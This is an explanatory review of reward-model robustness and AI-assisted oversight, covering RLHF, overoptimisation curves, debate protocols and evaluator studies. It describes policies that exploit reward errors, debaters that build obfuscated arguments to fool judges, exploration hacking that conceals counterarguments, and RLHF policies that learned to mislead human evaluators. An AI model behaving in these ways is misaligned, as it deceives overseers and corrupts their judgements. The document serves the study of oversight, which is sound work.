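# Whether AI-assisted oversight improves the robustness of learned reward models

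## What a robust reward model is and how AI can help to build one

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare outputs and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the language model (called the policy) then trains to earn high scores from the reward model. By 2023, RLHF had become the main method for preparing language models for release, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023), a survey of RLHF's weaknesses.

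A reward model only approximates human judgement, so a policy that trains against it for long enough tends to find outputs that score well without being good. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, so a policy could easily raise its score by apologising. The people who supply the judgements also make mistakes, and trained models can mislead them.

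Scalable oversight is research on how to supervise AI systems well when human time and expertise are limited. One of its main ideas is to have AI systems help judge outputs, for instance by pointing out flaws or giving the verdict themselves. It isn't obvious that this makes the reward harder to exploit. An AI helper may catch errors that people miss, but it also makes errors of its own, and a policy can learn to exploit those instead.

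### From comparisons to a trained policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, gives an example of how a reward model is trained and used. The team hired 40 contractors to write demonstrations of good answers, then fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on those demonstrations. The contractors also ranked different outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, the team trained the fine-tuned model against the reward model with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Labellers preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

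The step from rankings to scores usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write $r_\theta(x,y)$ for the score that a reward model with parameters $\theta$ gives to output $y$ for prompt $x$. The assumption is that a person prefers output $y_w$ to output $y_l$ with a probability that depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

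A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training looks for the $\theta$ that makes the recorded choices as likely as possible, which means minimising the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of human comparisons, $y_w$ the preferred output and $y_l$ the rejected one, as in *OpenRLHF* (2024), which describes a software framework for this kind of training. A pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the preferred output scores 1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it.

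The policy $\pi$ then trains to maximise the score minus a penalty. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is the average, over the policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely the policy is to produce each output than the starting model was. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalized. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) explains that one purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy's outputs close to the samples the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable.

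### Two senses of robustness

Writers use "robust" for two properties of a reward model. Out-of-distribution accuracy is the share of correct verdicts on inputs unlike the training data, such as new topics, another model's outputs, or bad answers with attractive formatting. Robustness under optimisation is how well the score keeps matching true quality while a policy searches for outputs that score highly. An experimenter chooses the inputs for a test of out-of-distribution accuracy, whereas optimisation selects outputs by score and so collects those that the reward model overrates.

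A reward model can do well on ordinary test pairs and still fail once a policy optimises against it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A generator produces three outputs with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%, and their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward mixes acceptability with a spurious component, so it ranks the two common outputs correctly but puts the rare, worst one on top. It orders about 92% of pairs of different outputs drawn from this generator correctly. But a policy that maximises reward under a KL penalty multiplies each output's starting probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the output's reward and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the worst output's reward is 0.1 higher than the best's. The odds of worst against best start at about 1 to 25 and barely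 change when $\lambda = 1$, but they become 6 to 1 when $\lambda = 0.02$.

The best-known benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, measure accuracy, which *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) describes as how often a reward model picks the preferred output of a pair. RM-Bench includes pairs that set style against substance. The same paper cites work from 2025 in which accuracy on human preferences predicted the outcome of RLHF better than other such metrics. However, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy, and reward models of similar accuracy led to quite different policies. A higher benchmark score for a reward model with AI-made labels is therefore useful, but only weak evidence that the model will remain reliable when a policy is trained against it.

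### The overoptimisation curve

Measuring robustness under optimisation requires knowing the true quality of outputs at every stage of the search, and human labels are too expensive for that. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead treated the scores of the InstructGPT project's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, a method that later experiments have copied. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the higher-scoring output as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

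They did this in two ways. One was best-of-N sampling: draw N outputs, keep the one with the highest proxy score, train nothing. Its KL divergence from the starting policy has an exact formula, $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which comes to 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. The other was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, and the gold score set to zero at the start, two simple formulas fitted the results:

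$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients differ between the methods, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty coefficient above. Roughly, $\alpha$ is the rate of early improvement and $\beta$ is the rate at which exploitation reduces it. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-N and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, best-of-N does best at $d = 2$, or about 150 samples, and at $d = 4$ the outputs are no better than at the start. The researchers proposed the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it held when they later extended the experiment to N = 60,000.

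Larger proxies reached higher gold scores, and their coefficients changed smoothly with the number of parameters. In reinforcement learning $\alpha$ hardly changed, so the improvement came from a smaller $\beta$. More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but below about 2,000 comparisons proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as much data helped a good deal, while repeating the same data four times made no difference. A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less than one of 1.2 billion because it started with a higher score, but both peaked at nearly the same KL distance. The KL penalty worked only like early stopping and did not raise the gold score at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

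Gao et al. also report weak evidence that two proxies with equal validation loss hold up equally well against best-of-1,000 sampling, whether they reached that loss through model size or through data. This supports accuracy as a predictor of robustness more than *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* does, possibly because all of Gao et al.'s proxies shared one architecture and one source of labels.

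A more recent example comes from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which trains policies on scores against written criteria. On medical questions, the proxy and gold scores rise together at first, so the policy really is improving. The gold score peaks at 31.2% around step 240 and then falls, while the proxy keeps rising to 72%. The gap between them widens from 29 to 44 points, and by step 600 the policy is worse than it was at step 240. The important features of such a curve are the height of the gold peak, how much optimisation it takes to get there, and how steeply the gold score falls afterwards. A falling gold score is more alarming than a wide gap alone, since a proxy may exaggerate real progress. KL distances should not be compared across methods, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-N for the same gain.

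Outside the laboratory, a developer sees only the proxy reward and cannot tell when true performance has peaked. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, therefore give more weight to a reward that holds its peak through many training steps than to one with a slightly higher peak.

Independent, normally distributed noise does not explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that selecting for a high proxy score then still raises the expected gold score, by the increase in the proxy score times $\mathrm{Var}(X)/(\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z))$. If the variances are equal, the gold score rises half as much as the proxy score. For the gold score to fall, the noise must have a different distribution, or the errors must be concentrated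 among the outputs that the search moves toward. AI labels may well be more consistent than human ones, which removes noise, but a policy can exploit mistakes that are consistent.

The rise and fall is common but not inevitable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. However, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect proxy may instead produce steady improvement, immediate decline, or a dip followed by a recovery. A proxy that is wrong by the same constant everywhere does no harm, because it ranks outputs in the same order as the true reward.

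Gao's experiment has a major limitation for studying AI assistance, because its labels are correct by construction. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation in the 2023 conference version. Their setting captures the mismatch between the reward model and the labels, but not the mismatch between the labels and what people actually want, which can arise when labellers choose an output that only appears to do what they intended. They also regard their curves as a lower bound on overoptimisation, because the proxy and gold models are correlated. AI help could address either mismatch. Cheap AI labels let a developer fit the reward model to more data. Critiques that help a person notice a hidden flaw improve the labels themselves, but an experiment with perfect labels cannot measure that benefit.

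More data alone helps rather little. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They derive a ceiling on the achievable gain that grows like $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL budget. If this formula is taken at face value, increasing the comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the data-limited ceiling by only about a quarter. The peak gold scores closely followed the predicted square root of $\log M$ ($R^2$ of 0.992 for the smallest proxy, though plain $\log M$ fitted it almost as well), and the trend persisted when random noise flipped a third of the labels. The noise was again harmless and unsystematic, and the experiment used neither human preferences nor an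 actual training run.

### Where AI can enter

AI can take part at several points between the output and the reward, and it makes a large difference which one an experiment studies.

| Role of AI | Who gives the verdict | What the policy trains against |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct human feedback) | A person | A learned reward model |
| Helps a person to label | A person who has read an AI's comments | A learned reward model |
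| Replaces the human label | A language model | A learned reward model |
| Argues before the judge | A person or a language model | Either a reward model fitted to the verdicts or the judge itself |
| Serves as the reward | A language model that scores each output during training | An AI judge, usually frozen |

AI plays the smallest role when a critic, a model that points out flaws, comments on an output before a person judges it. Developers who want to avoid the human effort can instead have a language model label which output is better and train the reward model on those labels. This is one meaning of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and Wang and colleagues note that the reward then inherits the labelling model's blind spots. Kenton and colleagues use the same name for a method in which a language model acts as judge and supplies the reward directly. Their judge evaluated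 each answer eight times, and the reward was the share of favourable verdicts.

Argument can be added to any of these. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, describe a series of options for an AI judge, each building on the last. In the first, the judge sees only the problem and the proposed answer. In consultancy, the model that wrote the answer also defends it, unopposed. In debate, a critic speaks as well, and if the defender and critic are being trained, the judge's verdict determines their rewards. The reasons for expecting debate to favour the truth are theoretical.

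A learned reward model, in the strict sense, is one that developers fitted to labels for outputs, whether those labels came from unaided people, assisted people or AI systems. A frozen AI judge is a general language model with a prompt or some fine-tuning that nobody updates while the policy trains. Most recent training experiments use frozen judges, so applying their results to learned reward models requires care. One difference is that a reward model trained on assisted labels scores new outputs without assistance. It has to predict what a person would have concluded after reading a critique, even though no critique of that output exists. A frozen judge in a debate receives a new critique of every output, from a critic that may be training alongside the policy.

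Developers can also correct some of the errors a policy has learned to exploit by refitting a learned reward model on the policy's latest outputs, which they can't do with a judge that stays frozen. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a training run of total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model each time, adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score.

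Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) serves as an upper benchmark for learned reward models. In RLVR, a program checks the final answer against a known one, as in mathematics, or runs tests on code. Wang and colleagues note that it can still reward a correct answer reached through bad reasoning. It is also unavailable for most of the work that people find hard to judge.

### Measures of a judge and of a method

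Four measures recur in the evidence. The examples are based on a judge that accepts 90 of 100 right answers and 30 of 100 wrong ones.

The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts, here 30 out of 100. Elasky and colleagues focus on it because false positives do more damage in training than false negatives. A false positive rewards the policy for flawed work, while a false negative only withholds a reward from good work.

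For judges that give scores, the area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen right output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if the right outputs score 0.9 and 0.4 and the wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2, three of the four right-wrong pairs are in the correct order and the AUC is 0.75.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) condenses all four combinations of verdict and truth into a number between −1 and 1, with 0 for a judge no better than chance. If the judge accepts $a$ right answers and rejects $b$, and accepts $c$ wrong answers and rejects $d$,

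$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{ad - cb}{\sqrt{(a+c)(a+b)(c+d)(b+d)}}$$

For the judge above, the MCC is $(90\cdot 70 - 30\cdot 10)/\sqrt{120\cdot 100\cdot 100\cdot 80} \approx 0.61$. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a decline in the MCC over training, and prefer it to accuracy because the mix of right and wrong answers distorts it less. The mix still has some effect. If the judge's error rates stay the same and the policy improves until 180 of its 200 answers are right, the judge's accuracy rises from 80% to 88%, but the MCC drops to 0.49. A falling MCC is thus a clearer sign of hacking when the policy's own accuracy is flat or falling.

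Performance gap recovered is a method's gain over a baseline divided by an upper reference line's gain over the same baseline. Kenton and colleagues report peak accuracies of 72.6% for a policy trained against an AI judge alone (the baseline), 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with RLVR (the reference line), so debate recovered 2.1 of 4.7 points, or about 45%. The percentage sounds larger than the gain because the gap was narrow. It also compares only peak accuracies, so it leaves out what happened to the policies afterwards.

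## Theoretical arguments for and against AI assistance

The case for AI assistance starts from the idea that judging work is easier than doing it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) assumes that this holds for many of the tasks people care about. If so, people can train a policy to do things they can't do themselves. Extending the argument to work that people can't judge unaided also requires assuming that an AI assistant makes judging even easier and that the assistant improves as the policy does.

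Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modelling, in which a person trains a first agent with ordinary feedback, that agent helps the person judge a second agent on a harder task, and so on. One of their examples is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, so a person can train the assistants with ordinary feedback.

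### How well the premises hold

Complexity theory gives some support to the claim that judging an answer is easier than producing one. With known algorithms, it can take exponential time to find a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once, but checking a proposed trip is quick. Unlike a proposed trip, a long report or a large program doesn't contain everything a judge needs to be confident that it has no hidden flaw. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) treats this as a harder class of problem, because an answer may have a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. Leike and colleagues concede that a yes-or-no answer can be as hard to check as to produce, but they argue that asking for an explanation makes checking easier again. This is true only if bad explanations are hard to make convincing. Training makes these problems worse because it favours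 outputs that the judge overrates.

An AI assistant most plausibly helps when the judging can be split into parts. Leike and colleagues warn that the parts must cover everything. If nobody checks some aspect of a novel, for example, the agent trained on those evaluations may handle that aspect in any way. The person must also be able to tell real flaws from invented ones, and Irving and colleagues note that the report of a flaw can itself be flawed.

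Whether the assistant improves as fast as the policy depends on the design. A critic that is frozen while the policy trains doesn't improve. In recursive reward modelling, the assistant is always one generation behind the policy, and Leike and colleagues leave open whether its mistakes grow from one generation to the next. Having a model compete against a copy of itself keeps the two sides equally strong, but the copies probably miss the same errors.

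### Why average accuracy is the wrong target

Suppose a policy answers 60% of questions correctly and the judge accepts 90% of its correct answers. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge accepts 540 correct ones. With a false positive rate of 20%, it also accepts 80 of the 400 wrong ones, so 87% of accepted answers are correct. An assistant that halves the false positive rate to 10% raises that share to 93%. If optimisation then drives the false positive rate up to 80%, the judge accepts 320 wrong answers and the share drops to 63%, barely above the policy's 60% accuracy.

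The same calculation in terms of odds is

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{accepted})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{accepted})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{accepted}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{accepted}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

The last factor is 9 at a false positive rate of 10%, 4.5 at 20%, and 1.125 at 80%. At 90% it is 1, so the verdict carries no information.

A judge with a lower false positive rate can also be worse to train against. Suppose a policy gets 60% of answers right, its wrong answers are split equally among ten kinds, and two judges each accept 90% of right answers. The unaided judge accepts a random 20% of each kind of wrong answer. The assisted judge always accepts one kind and always rejects the other nine, so its false positive rate is 10%. On an ordinary test, 93% of the answers the assisted judge accepts are right, against 87% for the unaided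 judge. But the assisted judge gives a reward of 1 to the kind of wrong answer it accepts and an average of only 0.9 to right answers. Even if the policy still gets 60% right and only switches all its wrong answers to that kind, just 57% of accepted answers are right, which is worse than having no judge. The unaided judge gives every kind of wrong answer an average reward of 0.2, so its figure would stay at 87% after the same switch.

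This example was constructed to give this result. Unaided people also have systematic blind spots, and an assistant that corrects them would reverse the result. But the example does show that we should measure how often the judge accepts the kinds of wrong answer it accepts most readily, rather than its average accuracy on current outputs. The policy will move towards those kinds of wrong answer.

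### Debate and its equilibrium

Irving and colleagues propose training an opponent to find errors that a judge would miss. In their zero-sum game, two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a person decides who won. After training, people can use the opening answer without running the debate.

The central claim of "AI safety via debate" is that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, only honest strategies can form a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. An agent that lies loses to an opponent that refutes the lie, so it would do better by telling the truth.

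"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two debaters, Alice and Bob, advise a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The full tree of arguments about every destination is too big for the judge to read, but a single path through it, chosen by two strong opponents, is evidence about the whole tree.

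To estimate how much debate could widen the range of questions a person can judge, Irving and colleagues model the judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. This judge can solve problems in the class NP by checking a single answer with its supporting evidence. By judging a debate with polynomially many steps, it can solve any problem in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is much larger and that includes perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go.

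For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a million and how many of them lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half-counts is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until a single number remains, which takes about 20 rounds. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether that one number is prime.

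The proof assumes agents with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues list reasons to doubt that real debates will work as well. People tend to accept arguments for things they already believe. Training may also cycle, with both agents becoming honest and forgetting how to expose lies, until one goes back to lying and wins for a while. Irving and colleagues also don't know how honest the agents are when they are only close to equilibrium. Debate would still use a learned reward model. Because human time is scarce, Irving and colleagues would train a model to predict the human verdict and let it judge most debates. They argue that this model can be less capable than the debaters because judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, an assumption that debate with a human judge also relies on.

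### Obfuscated arguments

In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half-count is false, and with known methods that takes exponential work. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a liar who uses exponentially many. However, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form a person could check. For a large change to a program, this would mean explaining every piece of the code. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this written argument can be too long to produce even when the AI's own computation is short.

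Splitting a claim into parts and examining only one of them avoids the long write-up, but a dishonest debater can exploit it. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges. They fixed several problems but had no fix for obfuscated arguments, their term for arguments that contain a fatal error which is very hard to locate. A dishonest debater can often build such an argument.

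The clearest case uses a number that is the product of two large secret primes. Alice claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and asserts that no range contains one. Bob can tell from a quick standard test that she is lying, but to show which range contains a factor he would have to factor the number, and the security of RSA encryption depends on nobody being able to do that. If Alice makes ten claims in each of six rounds, only one of them false each time, and Bob guesses which, he has a one in a million chance of reaching the error.

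The judge can't reject every argument that is too long to check, because many honest arguments are also long. But it isn't safe to accept every argument that survives the opponent's objections, because obfuscated arguments survive them too. A policy trained on such verdicts would have found bad arguments that the judge accepts even when the critic is good.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, relieve Bob of having to find the error. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only says how probable each subclaim is. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn. In the last round human judgement settles the matter. Numbering the rounds downwards to $k=0$, Alice's reward in a round is

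$$r_k = \rho^{-k}\, s_k\,(v_k - p_k)$$

and Bob's is the opposite. Here $p_k$ is the probability Bob gave earlier to the claim now in dispute. To obtain $v_k$, the protocol draws a set of answers to the new subclaims from Bob's latest probabilities, and $v_k$ is 1 if those answers support the disputed claim and 0 if they don't. In the last round $v_k$ is the human verdict. Alice's complaint $s_k$ is $+1$ for "too low", $-1$ for "too high" and 0 for no complaint. The stakes grow by a factor of $\rho$ each round, so that an honest Alice who finally catches Bob out gains more than she lost earlier.

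Now suppose Alice obfuscates by giving ten subclaims, one of which is false, and nobody can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. The one she picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 0.1, and after another split of the same kind it is off by only 0.01. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from disputing his estimates. She still gets an opening reward that depends on how well Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer, but Bob can choose his estimates so that, on average, this reward tracks the truth.

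Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can get an expected reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the depth of the splitting. Against a suitable Bob, any Alice's expected reward is at most $P(\text{right})/\rho^{d+1}$ plus a small amount that Bob can shrink by computing more. Lying therefore lowers her expected reward. If Alice commits to her strategy first, her answers at equilibrium are right with a probability close to 1.

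The guarantee for honest provers requires that Alice can answer every subclaim that comes up and that her argument is stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Overturning the majority means discrediting a quarter of the positive studies, which gives $\rho = 4$. A proof with ten necessary steps has $\rho = 10$, because one wrong step in a random place makes each step only 10% likely to be wrong but always makes the conclusion fail. Mathematical proofs are thus a bad fit for the protocol, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving them to proof-checking software. An honest prover with only unstable arguments loses, which makes the protocol less useful but doesn't reward lies. A mistake in the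 definition of stability invalidated the main theorem of an earlier preprint, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

The guarantee also holds only on average over questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. Bob's compute is comparable to Alice's only when each claim splits into a few parts, because the bound contains a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, or about a billion for ten. Keeping $q$ small limits the benefit of stability, which helps most when $\rho$ is much smaller than $q$. The proof shows that a good Bob exists, but it constructs him with a procedure that requires the true answers, so nobody can run it. Only experiments with trained debaters can show whether training finds a good Bob.

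### From an honest game to an honest policy

A developer would have to show more than that the debate game is well designed. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Its four main claims are that training has come close to the best play in the debate game, that such play is mostly honest, that the agent stays honest once in use, and that the setting tolerates occasional errors.

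One weak point in the sketch is the quality of the reward, which depends on a model that simulates human judgement to decide the debates. The reward can be wrong if people misjudge an argument or if the model simulates their judgement inaccurately. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training and worry only about systematic ones, such as those caused by arguments that exploit a human bias. They think getting good human input will be among the hardest parts.

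Exploration is another. A model might avoid trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces it. For instance, it might conceal a counterargument from people by never using it. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and admit that nobody yet knows how to rule it out. One proposed check is to train Bob further while Alice stays fixed. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. But more exploration helps only if the reward is sound, because a policy that explores thoroughly will find more of the flaws in a flawed reward.

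Convergence is also uncertain. The proofs that such equilibria are easy to compute apply to games small enough to write out as a table, not to neural networks trained by gradient descent. Buhl and colleagues don't think current techniques can support a strong argument of this kind.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Developers who can't remove errors from a reward often rely on the KL penalty to stop the policy from exploiting them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as true quality plus an error, and shows that the penalty can fail when the error is heavy-tailed over the starting model's outputs. This means that the probability of an error above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$. Some policies then have arbitrarily high reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model, but their outputs are no better than the starting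 model's.

Such a policy almost always behaves like the starting model but very rarely produces an output with a huge error. Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $t^{-3}$. Raising the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% increases the average reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. Raising the chance of an error above 100,000 to 0.01% also increases it by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.002. If the chance were $e^{-t}$ instead, either change would require a KL divergence of about 10.

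If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true quality of the best policy without bound.

Kwa and colleagues prove that the bad policies exist, but they think ordinary training is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL divergence than to find one. They also examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found that the rewards looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. An automated search for gibberish that the larger model would score highly found nothing dangerous. Using the best result 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, for a KL divergence of about 13. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs.

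Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw the gold score fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent. In one of their examples, errors average zero at every level of quality and are never heavy-tailed, but they vary only among outputs of roughly average quality. Selecting the highest-scoring outputs then yields mediocre ones whose errors happen to raise their scores.

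An assistant that makes typical errors smaller does little to solve either problem. It would have to remove the extreme errors, or at least stop errors from being largest on outputs that aren't good. Capping the reward removes the extremes. Kenton and colleagues' reward is a share of favourable verdicts, so it can't exceed 1 and has no heavy tail. But a cap doesn't help with the tenth kind of wrong answer in the example above, which earns exactly 1. A cap can also distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that would ignore huge losses if its developer capped its rewards.

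### Correcting the reward with fresh labels

Some researchers doubt that a reward model has to be robust. They argue that when a policy exploits an error in the reward model, its outputs reveal the error. People label those outputs, and the developer retrains the reward model so that it no longer rewards the exploit. Other errors remain, but the reward model only has to be right about what the current policy does and might do next, not about every possible output. On this view, poor robustness means that the developer has to collect more labels.

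Leike and colleagues describe Atari experiments in which an agent trained against a frozen reward model kept raising its predicted score while its real score collapsed. They recommend collecting feedback throughout training so that people can correct such exploits. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into rounds and refitting the reward model between them would also help, although the benefit grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

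One objection to AI-assisted oversight is that the number of labels needed could grow exponentially if each correction fixes a single exploit and the reward model doesn't generalise from it. Long training runs on tasks beyond human ability would need the most labels, and people may not supply them fast enough to stop the policy from exploiting an error. A policy that has already been rewarded for bad behaviour might also respond to correction by hiding that behaviour better. Defenders answer that more capable models have so far needed fewer labels to learn what people want.

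The more serious difficulty is that relabelling works only if the labellers recognise bad outputs. New labels correct a reward model that mispredicts people's judgement, but if people also accept a bad output, each round of labels reinforces the error. An AI assistant helps most in this case, because a critique that exposes the flaw lets labellers correct the error. AI labels are also cheap enough to collect after every few training steps, but if they all come from one frozen judge, each round repeats that judge's mistakes.

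Even correct labels come after the policy has acted. Buhl and colleagues therefore limit their sketch, which also relies on continual retraining, to settings where a few bad decisions can do little damage before the next update.

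## Studies of human evaluators with and without AI help

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether people can still recognise a policy's bad outputs, as they must when relabelling, after it has been trained on a reward that imitates human judgement. Other researchers have given evaluators an AI assistant and measured whether it improves their verdicts. In those studies, it matters whether the assisted people also did better than the AI alone, because if they didn't, a developer could use the AI's verdicts without them. It also matters whether the model had been trained to produce outputs those people would approve of.

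### Unaided judgement before and after RLHF

Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). In the second, a policy wrote a Python program for a problem from APPS, a coding benchmark. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's unit tests (34 on average). Both policies had about 7 billion parameters and were trained with PPO.

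For the reading questions, the team tried two learned reward models. One imitated people's verdicts on about 8,500 answers with arguments, which other researchers had collected without a time limit. The other learned from about 39,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the replies of two models. The team had no large set of human verdicts for the programs, so it gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest unit tests. People in a pilot study had judged programs in much the same way, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The correlation between this rule and human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

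The team then hired 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, to judge the answers. They could read the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. For each task, the evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions, some produced before training and some after, without knowing which were which.

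| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model from untimed verdicts | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

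True accuracy barely rose in any of the three runs, so most of the extra approval did not come from more accurate outputs. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so it shows that the policy's wrong outputs had become more convincing. In the first row, people ended up giving wrong verdicts more often than they would have by guessing at random.

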